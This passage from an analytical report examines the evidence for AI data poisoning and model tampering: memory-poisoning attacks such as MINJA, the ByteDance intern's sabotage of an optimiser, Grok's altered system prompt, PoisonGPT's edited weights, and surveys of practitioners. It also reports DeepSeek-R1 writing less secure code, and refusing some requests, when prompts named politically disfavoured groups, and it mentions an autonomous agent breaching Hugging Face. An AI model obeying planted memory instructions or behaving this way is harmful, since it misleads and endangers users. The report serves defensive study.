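Supporters of such projects cite the finding that about 250 documents, all teaching the same response to the same trigger, can be enough to poison a model. Random programming errors, however, have little in common, and making a model worse at programming in general (availability poisoning) probably takes a much larger share of the data. If Poison Fountain got a million pages of 1,000 tokens each into a training set of 11 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.009% of it. The web already has plenty of bad code, and a developer can discard some of it by checking whether it runs. When the project started, Landymore wrote that it remained to be seen how many websites would join and whether AI companies could easily filter out the data.

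By August 2026 a wider movement hoped that future models would learn from enough bad material to become unreliable, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. AdNews reported that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning, created in January, had 46,000 followers. Reddit had taken no action against the group because it considered the posts "clearly satire". One of the posts behind DuckDuckGo's false report of Donald Trump's death gave Vice President Vance's age as 205 and said that his bite was supposed to give people superpowers.

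The DuckDuckGo answer, which the search engine appears to have since corrected, is the movement's most visible success, but it was retrieval poisoning. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that such attacks are "pretty effective" at influencing what an AI understands. That may be true of search summaries, but neither Landymore nor AdNews reports a case in which protesters' material changed a trained model. For now, Poison Fountain and the Reddit campaigns are therefore only attempts at poisoning, though the posts may end up in training data later because developers value Reddit's conversations.

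### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Retrieval poisoning can also target the notes that many AI assistants keep about their users. A false note can influence an assistant for months.

Companies have already tried this for commercial advantage. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding businesses that had hidden instructions behind website buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button sent the user's assistant both the request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The instructions Microsoft found are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but weaker evidence that assistants saved them or that users later got worse advice.

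TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a more harmful, hypothetical version from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page with hidden text naming a certain firm as the official provider of emergency travel bookings. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that firm. Researchers have demonstrated similar attacks. In one experiment, called MINJA, they used only ordinary queries to get false records into an assistant's memory more than 95% of the time, and the full attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. A later study noted that the experiment's conditions were idealised.

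A planted memory is easier to investigate than poisoned training data. The user can open the memory settings, find the false note, delete it and ask the question again. Forcepoint recommends storing each memory's source alongside it, which an investigator could also use to trace where the note came from.

### How to tell training from search

If a chatbot tells a user that President Zelensky banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, one of the false claims in NewsGuard's test, the answer alone may not show where the claim came from. The chatbot may have found a Pravda article through search, or its model may have learned the claim in training. It may also have no information on the matter and be repeating the premise of a question that began "Why did Zelensky ban...".

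The easiest way to check whether a model got a claim from search is to switch search off. If the same model makes the claim often with search and never without it, the claim almost certainly came from search. The tester needs to use the same version of the model, start a new conversation each time, turn off saved memories, and repeat the question because answers vary. A test without search is hard to arrange in some consumer apps, because the company may add search results without saying so. If the model still makes the claim without search, the tester has to rule out the possibility that it guessed.

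Invented claims can help test whether a model's false answer came from propaganda. Nobody has published an article saying that Zelensky banned a particular chess app, so a model can't have learned this from propaganda. If it agrees with the chess claim as often as with the Truth Social claim, the propaganda probably isn't responsible for either answer. Neither NewsGuard's test nor the one by Alyukov and colleagues included this comparison. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the chatbots weren't guessing, partly because several of them made the same mistakes. But chatbots that all tend to say "yes" would also make the same mistakes.

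Dates can rule out training altogether. If a claim first appeared after a model's training data ended, the model can't have learned it from that data. One can also compare an older model with a newer one, both without search, on claims that a campaign spread between their cut-off dates. The newer model will differ in other ways too, so the comparison needs similar false claims that the campaign did not spread:

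effect of the campaign = (change for planted claims) − (change for other claims)

Suppose the older model supports 4% of both kinds of claim, and the newer one supports 10% of the planted claims and 8% of the others. Support rose by 6 percentage points for the planted claims and 4 for the others, so the campaign might account for the 2-point difference. To distinguish an effect that small from chance at the usual 95% level, a tester would need about 2,300 independent answers for each of the four percentages, or more than 9,000 in all. Tests with 416 or 450 answers are far too small to do this.

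Distinctive wording can show that a particular text was in the training data, as it did with the RT article, and Pravda's translation errors might be useful in the same way. If a model without search reproduced a long passage from the French article, including "The Column", the match would be hard to explain as coincidence. The error alone would prove little, because another translation program might make it too. The tester should also try passages of similar style that were never online, to see how often the model predicts the next words correctly. Failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that it was not in the training data, because models memorise only part of that data.

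The same problem affects reports that a model has learned a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its safety rules, from copies posted online. The usual evidence is that the published text, or just its author's name, makes the model break those rules. But the chatbot may have found the text through a web search, or the prompt may work even on models that weren't trained on it. A fair test would turn off search and compare the published jailbreak with new ones of similar design, on models from before and after its publication. Without those comparisons, such a report is at best a reason to investigate further.

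The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected documents, as the online shop could do with its fake accounts. For a large model this is very expensive, and outsiders can do it only in the rare cases where the developer has published both the training data and the training program. A developer could instead test a smaller model, or continue training from a copy saved partway through, once with the documents and once without them. The public would learn more even from a simple search of the training data for Pravda's web addresses than from another round of questions to chatbots.

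## Tampering with models, code and training runs

Tampering with a model's code, instructions or parameters usually leaves one altered file to find, and often a record of who altered it and when, whereas a developer who suspects data poisoning may have to search billions of documents for a few hundred bad ones. Several companies have published accounts of such tampering or of malicious software distributed with models, and in one case the person accused has admitted part of what happened.

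### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August. The company said in a statement quoted by Futurism that the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, but had not affected commercial projects, online services or its large models. ByteDance also reported the intern to the intern's university and to industry associations, according to the South China Morning Post.

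Chinese media called the affair a "poisoning" and named the intern as Tian Keyu. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, describes an internal notice from November 2024 in which ByteDance wrote that the intern had attacked training runs in June and July by writing and altering code, because the intern was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. The company sued Tian for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), which Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) notes is an unusually large sum to claim from an intern.

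The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on the ruling. The payment is one-sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for. ByteDance's appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026.

Some early coverage overstated the damage. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) put it at $10 million in the headline, although ByteDance had called reports of losses on that scale, and of more than 8,000 affected processors, seriously exaggerated.

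Tian at first denied everything. An unnamed person told Yicai Global that Tian had blamed another intern and reported defamation to the police. In October 2026, shortly after reports that his new company had raised nearly $30 million, he gave a different account on a podcast. DoNews' *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026) quotes him as saying that he used GPT to write a program to stop or freeze a fellow intern's jobs, because that intern had been stopping other people's. He said he did this about five times in ten days, and that it was not "poisoning".

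Within a day, former colleagues published a much longer list of accusations, signed by five of them. They allege that the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July 2024 and affected two projects, the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku. One alleged change was to the optimiser, the part of a training program that adjusts the model's parameters.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its error is w². The slope of the error is 2w, and at each step the optimiser subtracts a tenth of the slope from w. Starting from 10, w goes to 8 after one step and about 1.1 after ten. If somebody makes the optimiser add that amount instead, and leaves the data unchanged, w goes to 12 after one step and about 62 after ten.

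According to the colleagues, Tian also doubled the size of the steps while the logs still showed normal values, and made machines occasionally fail to synchronise, which froze the whole job. Developers usually shuffle their data in a fixed order so they can replay a failed run. The colleagues say that he tied the order to the current time, so they could never reproduce a fault.

The colleagues base this on files they say they found in Tian's personal directory, and they say they caught him on 30 July. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked some of the signatories and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku project. Those two were therefore in a position to know what had happened, but this doesn't authenticate the files. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, a web page from December 2024, already alleged five months of sabotage, so the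 colleagues did not make up the longer period in response to the podcast. The page may come from the same people, though, which would make it weak corroboration. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which goes through the allegations in detail, calls them a one-sided account and notes that Tian had not answered them.

Both sides agree that Tian deliberately used code to disrupt at least one colleague's training runs. They disagree about how long this lasted, how he did it and whom it affected.

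One allegation comes close to data poisoning. The colleagues say Tian added noise to the parameters of a text encoder that LlamaGen used. The encoder converts captions into lists of numbers, and the image generator learns from those numbers. If the noise altered those numbers, LlamaGen trained on corrupted data even though nobody had changed the captions. Even then, this wouldn't be a confirmed incident, because nobody has identified a deployed model that the noise affected.

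### Grok's instructions

Chatbot operators normally put instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. Changing this prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour immediately, without any training.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI, whose explanation Gizmodo quotes, somebody made "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The modified prompt instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change and said somebody had circumvented its review process for such changes.

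The timing is good evidence that the change caused Grok's strange replies. They appeared on the day of the change, and by the next day Grok seemed normal again. Testing the effect of poisoned data in the same way would require retraining the model.

The evidence about the person responsible is much weaker. xAI named nobody and gave no motive, and only xAI has the records that would show whether the change was unauthorised. A company in this position has a reason to blame a rogue employee. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for biased answers in February. xAI has since published Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders look for later changes but doesn't help them identify who made the one in May.

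### Malware in model files

Many model files can hold programs, although a model file should need to hold only numbers. Developers have long saved models in a Python format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Python runs these instructions when somebody opens the file, so an attacker can add one that starts another program.

In February 2025 The Hacker News reported that the security company ReversingLabs had found two models on Hugging Face with malicious code in their pickle files. The code was at the beginning of a deliberately broken file, which helped it evade detection. Python reads a pickle file in order, so it can run the code before it reaches the broken part. Newer formats that store only numbers prevent this, unless the user also runs a program that came with the model.

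Attackers can ask users to run a malicious script themselves. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with an almost identical description. Its instructions were to run an accompanying script, which displayed fake training output while it fetched a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

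The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns. The number of victims is unknown, since many of the downloads were probably fake and a real user could download the files without running the script. Hugging Face removed the repository. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories from another account.

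None of this made the model misbehave. If a user had deleted the script before running it, the computer would have been safe and any model in the repository would have worked as before. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script to wipe the computer and change their passwords. Neither step would help against a backdoor in a model, which can be present even when the file is in the safest format and passes every virus scan.

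The security company Vectra AI, in *Data poisoning* (2026), nevertheless calls the case "artifact poisoning" and presents it as evidence that the threat of data poisoning "is no longer theoretical". The page later says that the attack worked as ordinary malware. It also cites a count by JFrog, another security company, of 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. We can't tell from this total how common backdoors are without knowing how many of the models had altered parameters rather than just malicious code.

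A malicious dataset can be used for attacks other than data poisoning. In July 2026 an intruder used one to break into Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, which let the intruder run code on one of the company's machines, steal login details and move on to other machines. The attack did not require a model to train on the dataset. An autonomous AI agent system carried it out, and Hugging Face reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets.

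### The PyTorch dependency

PyTorch is a widely used software library for building and training models. It relies on smaller packages, which an installer fetches automatically. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to the public Python package index. PyTorch already had a package with that name on its own server, but the installer gave priority to the public index and fetched the malicious one.

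PyTorch learned of this on 30 December and warned anyone who had installed its experimental "nightly" version on Linux since the 25th. The stable version was unaffected. The package contained a program that copied information about the computer, up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and the keys used to log in to other machines. The program ran only if the user's code loaded the package, and PyTorch did not load it by default. To prevent a repeat, PyTorch renamed its own package and registered a harmless placeholder under the new name.

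The person responsible claimed to be an ethical researcher looking for vulnerable companies, and promised to delete the data. Experts cited in TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* doubted the claim because the package took login keys and password files and tried to avoid detection. Even if the claim was true, the package copied private files from people who had not agreed to take part in research.

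Tuovinen and Halunen included this case among the six incidents that met all their criteria because PyTorch is a machine-learning library. But their fourth criterion excludes conventional weaknesses in AI systems, and confusion between two packages with the same name could affect any Python project. Applying that criterion strictly would leave five incidents. Someone with stolen login keys could then alter a company's training data or models, but PyTorch's account describes only the theft of information.

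### PoisonGPT

Someone can also edit a model's parameters directly. *PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin, at the company Mithril Security, did this to GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. They used a published technique called ROME, which makes a small change to the parameters that link a subject to a fact about it, while disturbing other facts as little as possible. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon and answered other questions normally.

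Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with the "h" missing. According to the AI Incident Database, Mithril warned on the page that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but did not reveal that the model gave false information. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly admitted what it had done.

Huynh and Hardouin stress that the edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic language, so there was little reason to expect it to reveal an error about the Moon. A test of general knowledge might have caught the error, but only if it included a question on that fact.

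PoisonGPT was a demonstration by Mithril, which was about to launch a product for tracing where models come from. Despite its name, it involved no poisoned data, and Huynh and Hardouin report no users whom the model misled. It is still a useful warning, because malware scanners that can catch a malicious pickle file would have found nothing in the model.

### Why did DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code?

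Sometimes a model clearly behaves oddly, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone intended it. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote worse code when the prompt mentioned certain politically sensitive subjects.

CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of the system prompt. Some variations described the customer, such as a financial institution, and others added a political or geographical detail, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". None of these details was relevant to the task. CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, which produced 30,250 answers, and had another language model grade the security of the code. The grader agreed with a human on about 91% of a sample of 85 answers. CrowdStrike ran the model itself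 instead of using DeepSeek's app, so filters in the app could not have affected the results.

Vulnerable code appeared in 19% of the answers when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 43%, or about 8 percentage points, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

Each variation had only 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means that 68 were vulnerable when about 48 would be expected. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time in a single comparison. But comparing 120 variations with the baseline would produce about six "significant" differences even if the wording had no effect. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the variations that differed significantly included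 ones that mentioned Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked the model for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe security flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. The versions it wrote of a football fan club's website also had flaws, but much less serious ones. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task.

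CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, although the behaviour resembles a backdoor triggered by political words. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things in general. Other researchers have found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave elsewhere, an effect called emergent misalignment.

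The refusals are also evidence against a deliberate trap. Somebody who wanted Falun Gong to run vulnerable software would want the model to write it, but the model refused almost half of the requests. Still, a careful attacker might prefer a small effect that is easy to explain away, so the modest size of the effect doesn't rule out intent.

A smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers behaved similarly, and often worse. This suggests that the behaviour can spread through training data without anyone intending it to. Outsiders could test whether the worse code is a side effect of political training by training a comparable model to follow the same political rules, with no examples of code, and then checking the code it writes. If its code also got worse for Tibetan customers, there would be little reason to suspect that anyone did this deliberately. Otherwise, answering the question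 would require training records that only DeepSeek has.

The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had already listed CrowdStrike's finding in September 2025, as *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025). The finding is not a confirmed incident under the three-part test, because nobody has shown a hostile act or planted data.

### Why tampering is easier to prove

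| Case | What somebody changed | Main evidence | Still unknown or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Training jobs, by means of code | Tian's partial admission; files that colleagues say they found | Duration, methods and projects affected |
| Grok, 2025 | System prompt | Time of the change; normal replies after its reversal | Who did it, and why |
| Trending repository, 2026 | A script supplied with a model | The script and the malware it fetched | Number of victims |
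| PyTorch, 2022 | A software package | The package and the program inside it | The uploader's intent; number of victims |
| PoisonGPT | Model parameters | The makers' own account | Little: it was a demonstration |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Nothing that anyone has shown | Tests of the model's answers | Whether anyone intended the behaviour |

The malware cases have the best public evidence. HiddenLayer and PyTorch published file hashes, so other analysts can check that they are examining the same program. By contrast, a poisoned document may be an ordinary-looking web page, and its effect depends on the rest of the training data.

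In the cases inside companies, the important evidence is a dated record. Software teams routinely keep a history of changes to their code, and servers log who used them. An investigator with both can narrow a fault to one change and one account, although a stolen or shared account may point to the wrong person. Reversing the change then shows whether it caused the fault. Few web-scale datasets have a comparable history, with a date and a contributor for each document.

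Outsiders see these records only if the owner chooses to publish them. ByteDance and xAI both commented after their incidents had become public, and both could blame one person for a fault that was easy to reverse. A company that found poison in its training data would have to tell customers that the model itself was unreliable, perhaps without being able to say which answers were affected, and then pay to retrain it. Tampering may therefore seem more common than poisoning partly because companies can admit it more easily.

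The evidence of tampering is better, but it doesn't show that people have often altered models' outputs. The Grok case is the only one in which a known change altered a public chatbot's answers, and xAI's account suggests that an employee made it. The malware stole users' information, and the undisputed part of the ByteDance case is that research was interrupted. None of the six cases shows an outsider secretly editing the parameters of a model that people relied on.

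## What practitioners and companies say has happened to them

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about attacks on their AI systems, but their employees may still describe one in an interview or an anonymous questionnaire. Academic researchers who asked practitioners between 2020 and 2024 heard of very few cases of poisoning. In a 2025 commercial survey, 26% of organisations reported having suffered it. Most of that gap is probably due to differences in whom the researchers asked and how, rather than a sudden increase in attacks.

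### The attack that companies feared most

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, including both people who built models and people responsible for security. They went through a list of 11 attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, more than chose anything else. Six chose model stealing, in which somebody copies a model by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs. Another four chose backdoors, which the team counted separately. (The published counts add up to 29, so one of them must be slightly off.)

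The question was about what would hurt an organisation, not what had happened to it, so these answers measure worry. Kumar and colleagues suggest Tay as a reason for the worry, and a financial technology company told them it feared something like the "attack on Tay" in its own recommendations. If Tay's users were only exploiting a repeat command, the company's fear of poisoning was based on a case that didn't involve any.

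Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, even though the sample leaned towards security. Twenty-two of the organisations worked in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government, and about ten were cybersecurity companies. One security analyst, who was more concerned about phishing and malware, said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

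### Two cases among 139 practitioners

*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a later study by Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues based on 15 interviews, reports signs of "semi-automated fraud" against machine-learning systems in use. Such fraud may not involve training data. Most interviewees also lacked a clear idea of how attacks on a model differ from other security problems, which makes any answer about "attacks on AI" hard to interpret.

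Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues followed this up in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) with an anonymous questionnaire, which 139 practitioners filled in. The researchers asked whether they had already experienced "a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems". Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and eight of them had seen more than four. The researchers then asked for a short description of the most severe one.

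| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Attack not directly related to machine learning, such as a botnet | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

The 17.3% is therefore a poor measure of attacks on machine learning. Two of the people who answered yes described thefts of computing resources, one of them by cryptocurrency miners. Two of the three evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

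One of the two poisoning cases is a vague remark about systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". In the other, a respondent wrote that a partner company's employees who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort", which harmed the models.

This is one of the few reports anywhere of poisoning by insiders. The motive is easy to believe because the labellers had an obvious interest in the model's failure, and they didn't need to break into anything. But the report is a single sentence from an anonymous respondent. Stalling alone would not count as poisoning, and the respondent doesn't say how anyone told sabotage from careless work, or whether a model trained on the bad labels ever went into use. Under the three-part test, this is an uncorroborated report of an attempt. The company could have checked by retraining without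 the suspects' labels if it had a record of who labelled what.

Another respondent described an accident that might have been reported as poisoning if the investigation had stopped early. Asked how relevant poisoning was to their work, the respondent recalled "something kind of like a poisoning attack". One family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the previous one, which affected its deployment. The cause was a badly configured filter.

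Grosse and colleagues also tested whether respondents would call any threat relevant if it sounded technical enough. Among the real attacks, they included an invented one in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it far less relevant than the real attacks, so most were evidently thinking about the question, though some still reported high concern about it.

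Prompting also had a large effect. Before naming any attack, the researchers asked an open question about the most pressing security challenges in respondents' work. Poisoning came up seven times, and security problems unrelated to machine learning, such as access control, came up 35 times. After reading descriptions of the attacks, respondents rated poisoning as the most relevant. However, poisoning always came first in the questionnaire, and the researchers suspect that later attacks got lower ratings partly because respondents were tired.

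### How much can two cases tell us?

Two cases among 139 people is 1.4%. Even if the researchers had chosen their respondents at random, the true rate could be quite different. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is the rate p at which 139 people would report two cases or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^139 + 139p(1 − p)^138 + 9,591p²(1 − p)^137 = 0.025

The three terms are the chances of no cases, one case and two cases. Solving the equation gives an upper end of about 5.1%. The lower end is about 0.2%, the rate at which 139 people would report two or more cases only 2.5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a rate anywhere from one practitioner in 600 to one in 20.

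The respondents were not a random sample, though, and the formula does not correct for that. The researchers began with their own contacts and then messaged members of online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. People in such a community are more likely than others to have noticed poisoning. Nine people declined to take part after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had never encountered the problem or found it irrelevant, which would also push the rate up. One person declined for confidentiality reasons, which might push it down. As many as 35 respondents were academics with no industry experience. Excluding all 35 would make the rate 2 in 104, or 1.9%.

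The researchers' question could also have missed cases of poisoning, because the seventeen people who had seen more than one circumvention described only the worst. If all nine unclassifiable replies were about poisoning, the total would be 11 in 139, or 8%. All these figures are shares of people, not companies, so two colleagues could have described the same event. The events could also have happened at any time in people's careers.

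### Who can reach the training data

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) asked 271 practitioners about access, because an attacker can poison only data they can reach. The aim was to find out whether the attacks in research papers would be possible against the systems companies run.

Only 6.6% of respondents said that their training data was open to the public, while 71.6% said it was not accessible. Just 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs, which a backdoor attack normally requires.

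Many respondents with closed datasets had taken some of their data from public sources, where an outsider could have planted poisoned data beforehand. Among respondents with closed datasets, 47% used no public data, but 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned models made by someone else, which could already contain a backdoor.

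Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with an earlier literature review. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in that review, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. Fewer than 11% of the practitioners took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. About 30% used no public data, and another 20% used less than a tenth. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers have often assumed too powerful an attacker, and suggest that the small number of exposed systems may help explain why so few incidents are known.

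That explanation is weaker now that Souly and colleagues have shown that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a language model. If a company takes 5% of its million training examples from public sources, strangers have supplied 50,000 of them, which could be plenty. A small public share is therefore no longer very reassuring, although the review covered mostly image models and the results for language models don't transfer directly to them.

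The respondents could report only the routes into their data that they knew about, and the researchers warn that the real exposure may be greater. Most respondents also worked with fairly small datasets, so their answers are weak evidence about developers of large language models.

### Thirty-two incidents

A year later the group collected cases instead of asking about rates. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with newly collected ones in a database of 32 AI security incidents. That is many more than the six that passed Tuovinen and Halunen's test, but the 32 cover all kinds of attacks, not just poisoning.

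Many of the incidents happened because organisations had neglected standard security and privacy practices, which fits the idea that attackers prefer easy ways in. The collection can't show how common any attack is, because nobody knows how many organisations had no incidents or didn't report them. Grosse and colleagues also complain that published reports usually leave out important information about the company and its AI system, so it is often impossible to tell what the attacker wanted.

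### One organisation in four?

In September 2025 the press release *One in Four Organizations Fall Victim to AI Data Poisoning* (IO, 2025) reported a far higher figure. IO, formerly ISMS.online, sells a platform for managing security and privacy compliance. It had polled about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States, and 26% said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year.

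| Study | Respondents | Question | Answers about poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | 28 organisations | Which attack on a list would affect you most? | 10 chose poisoning and 4 chose backdoors |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 practitioners | Have you experienced a circumvention, and what was the worst? | 2 described poisoning (1.4%) |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | 271 practitioners | Who has access to your training data? | 6.6% said the public |
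| IO, 2025 | About 3,000 security managers | Has your organisation experienced data poisoning in the past year? (in substance) | 26% said yes |

IO's figure is about 18 times the one from 2022, even though it covers a single year instead of a whole career. Chance can't explain the difference, because with 3,000 respondents the margin of error on 26% is less than two percentage points. But a large sample doesn't correct the result if many respondents misunderstand the question.

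Respondents could easily misunderstand the survey question about poisoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* describes poisoning as occurring when attackers "seek to interfere" with training data, which would include failed attempts. A security manager might also say yes because a chatbot gave false answers, somebody uploaded a bad file, or there was a prompt injection. If 2% of organisations really had been poisoned and a quarter of the rest said yes by mistake, the survey would report 26.5%. The invented threat in the 2022 questionnaire is a simple way to check for this problem, since anyone who reports an attack that doesn't exist is probably misreading the other questions too.

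An organisation also needs to train or fine-tune a model before anyone can poison its training data. If half of the organisations in IO's sample only used other companies' chatbots, the 26% that reported poisoning would be 52% of those with their own training data. That would be a surprisingly high rate for an attack that few have described in public.

Another of IO's results suggests that either its sample is unusual or its respondents read questions loosely. According to ISMS.online's *State of Information Security Report 2025* (2025), the full account of the survey, 71% of organisations received fines in the previous year, which is hard to believe of businesses in general. The same report lists data poisoning among "emerging concerns", which is odd because a quarter of respondents said it had already happened to them.

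As a rough comparison, 43% of businesses in the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reported a cyber security breach or attack of any kind in the previous 12 months. IO's figure for poisoning alone is 60% as large. The two surveys covered different populations, and a firm with a security manager is probably bigger than the average British business and more likely to notice attacks. Even so, one would expect a specialised attack on training data to be much rarer than all other attacks combined.

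Trade journalists mostly treated the figure as a fact about companies rather than about survey answers. SC Media's *AI data poisoning prevalence examined* (2025) took it to indicate "a higher prevalence than previously thought". It also notes that reports of deepfake-related attacks in IO's survey fell from 33% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. The drop may be real, but such a large change in one year could also mean that answers to this kind of question are unstable.

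IO has a commercial interest in the result, since companies that fear poisoning are more likely to buy compliance software. That doesn't make the figure false, and some of the 780 or so organisations behind it may well have suffered a real attack. A few detailed descriptions from them, even anonymous ones, would be better evidence than the percentage. In *How data poisoning works*, a column for Professional Security, IO suggested that there may be more cases "we don't know about". This is possible, but the survey can't be used to tell how many of the cases it counted were poisoning.

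### The argument from attackers' costs

If the low figures are closer to the truth, one explanation is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. This argument emerged at a research seminar in Germany in July 2022, which opened with a talk by Kathrin Grosse about her survey of practitioners. Several people from industry said that "real attackers guess". They were contrasting real attackers with those in research papers, who often calculate gradients to work out which small changes to an input would most affect a model's output.

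In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) set out to test the remark. A cybersecurity company gave them data from a deep-learning system that detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

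The team also studied a 2021 contest in which participants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries (attempts) as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last. The third-place entrants needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. A criminal who is paid by results might well prefer the faster approach, yet researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries and leave out human time. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed from leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in dollars.

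This is good evidence that simple methods often work, but all of it concerns evasion. On one of the last slides of their conference talk, the team repeats the question of whether real attackers compute gradients and answers, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris define a company's risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and put the probability of poisoning at about zero for the average company. Someone who can alter a large amount of a company's data, they argue, can probably find a more profitable use for that access. They make a similar point about evasion in hospitals, where an intruder who wanted to change a patient's diagnosis could edit the medical record instead of altering the scan to deceive a model.

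The near-zero probability is an assumption. Raff and colleagues say that the values in their table come from the scenario and their own judgement. As support, they cite one thorough evaluation that found poisoning was often ineffective and a 2022 survey of the poisoning literature that did not identify any real-life examples. They also looked through published case studies, mainly in MITRE's catalogue, and found no poisoning by an attacker with little or no inside knowledge of the system.

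But they had first removed every case that relied on human effort alone, including Tay, and every case without a detailed outside reference. If real attackers mostly use crude methods, as Apruzzese and colleagues found, a search that excludes those methods will find few real attackers. The spammers who reported their own mail to Gmail as "not spam" needed no inside knowledge, and whoever sent altered files to Microsoft's antivirus system in 2013 apparently needed very little. Neither had to break into the company's systems.

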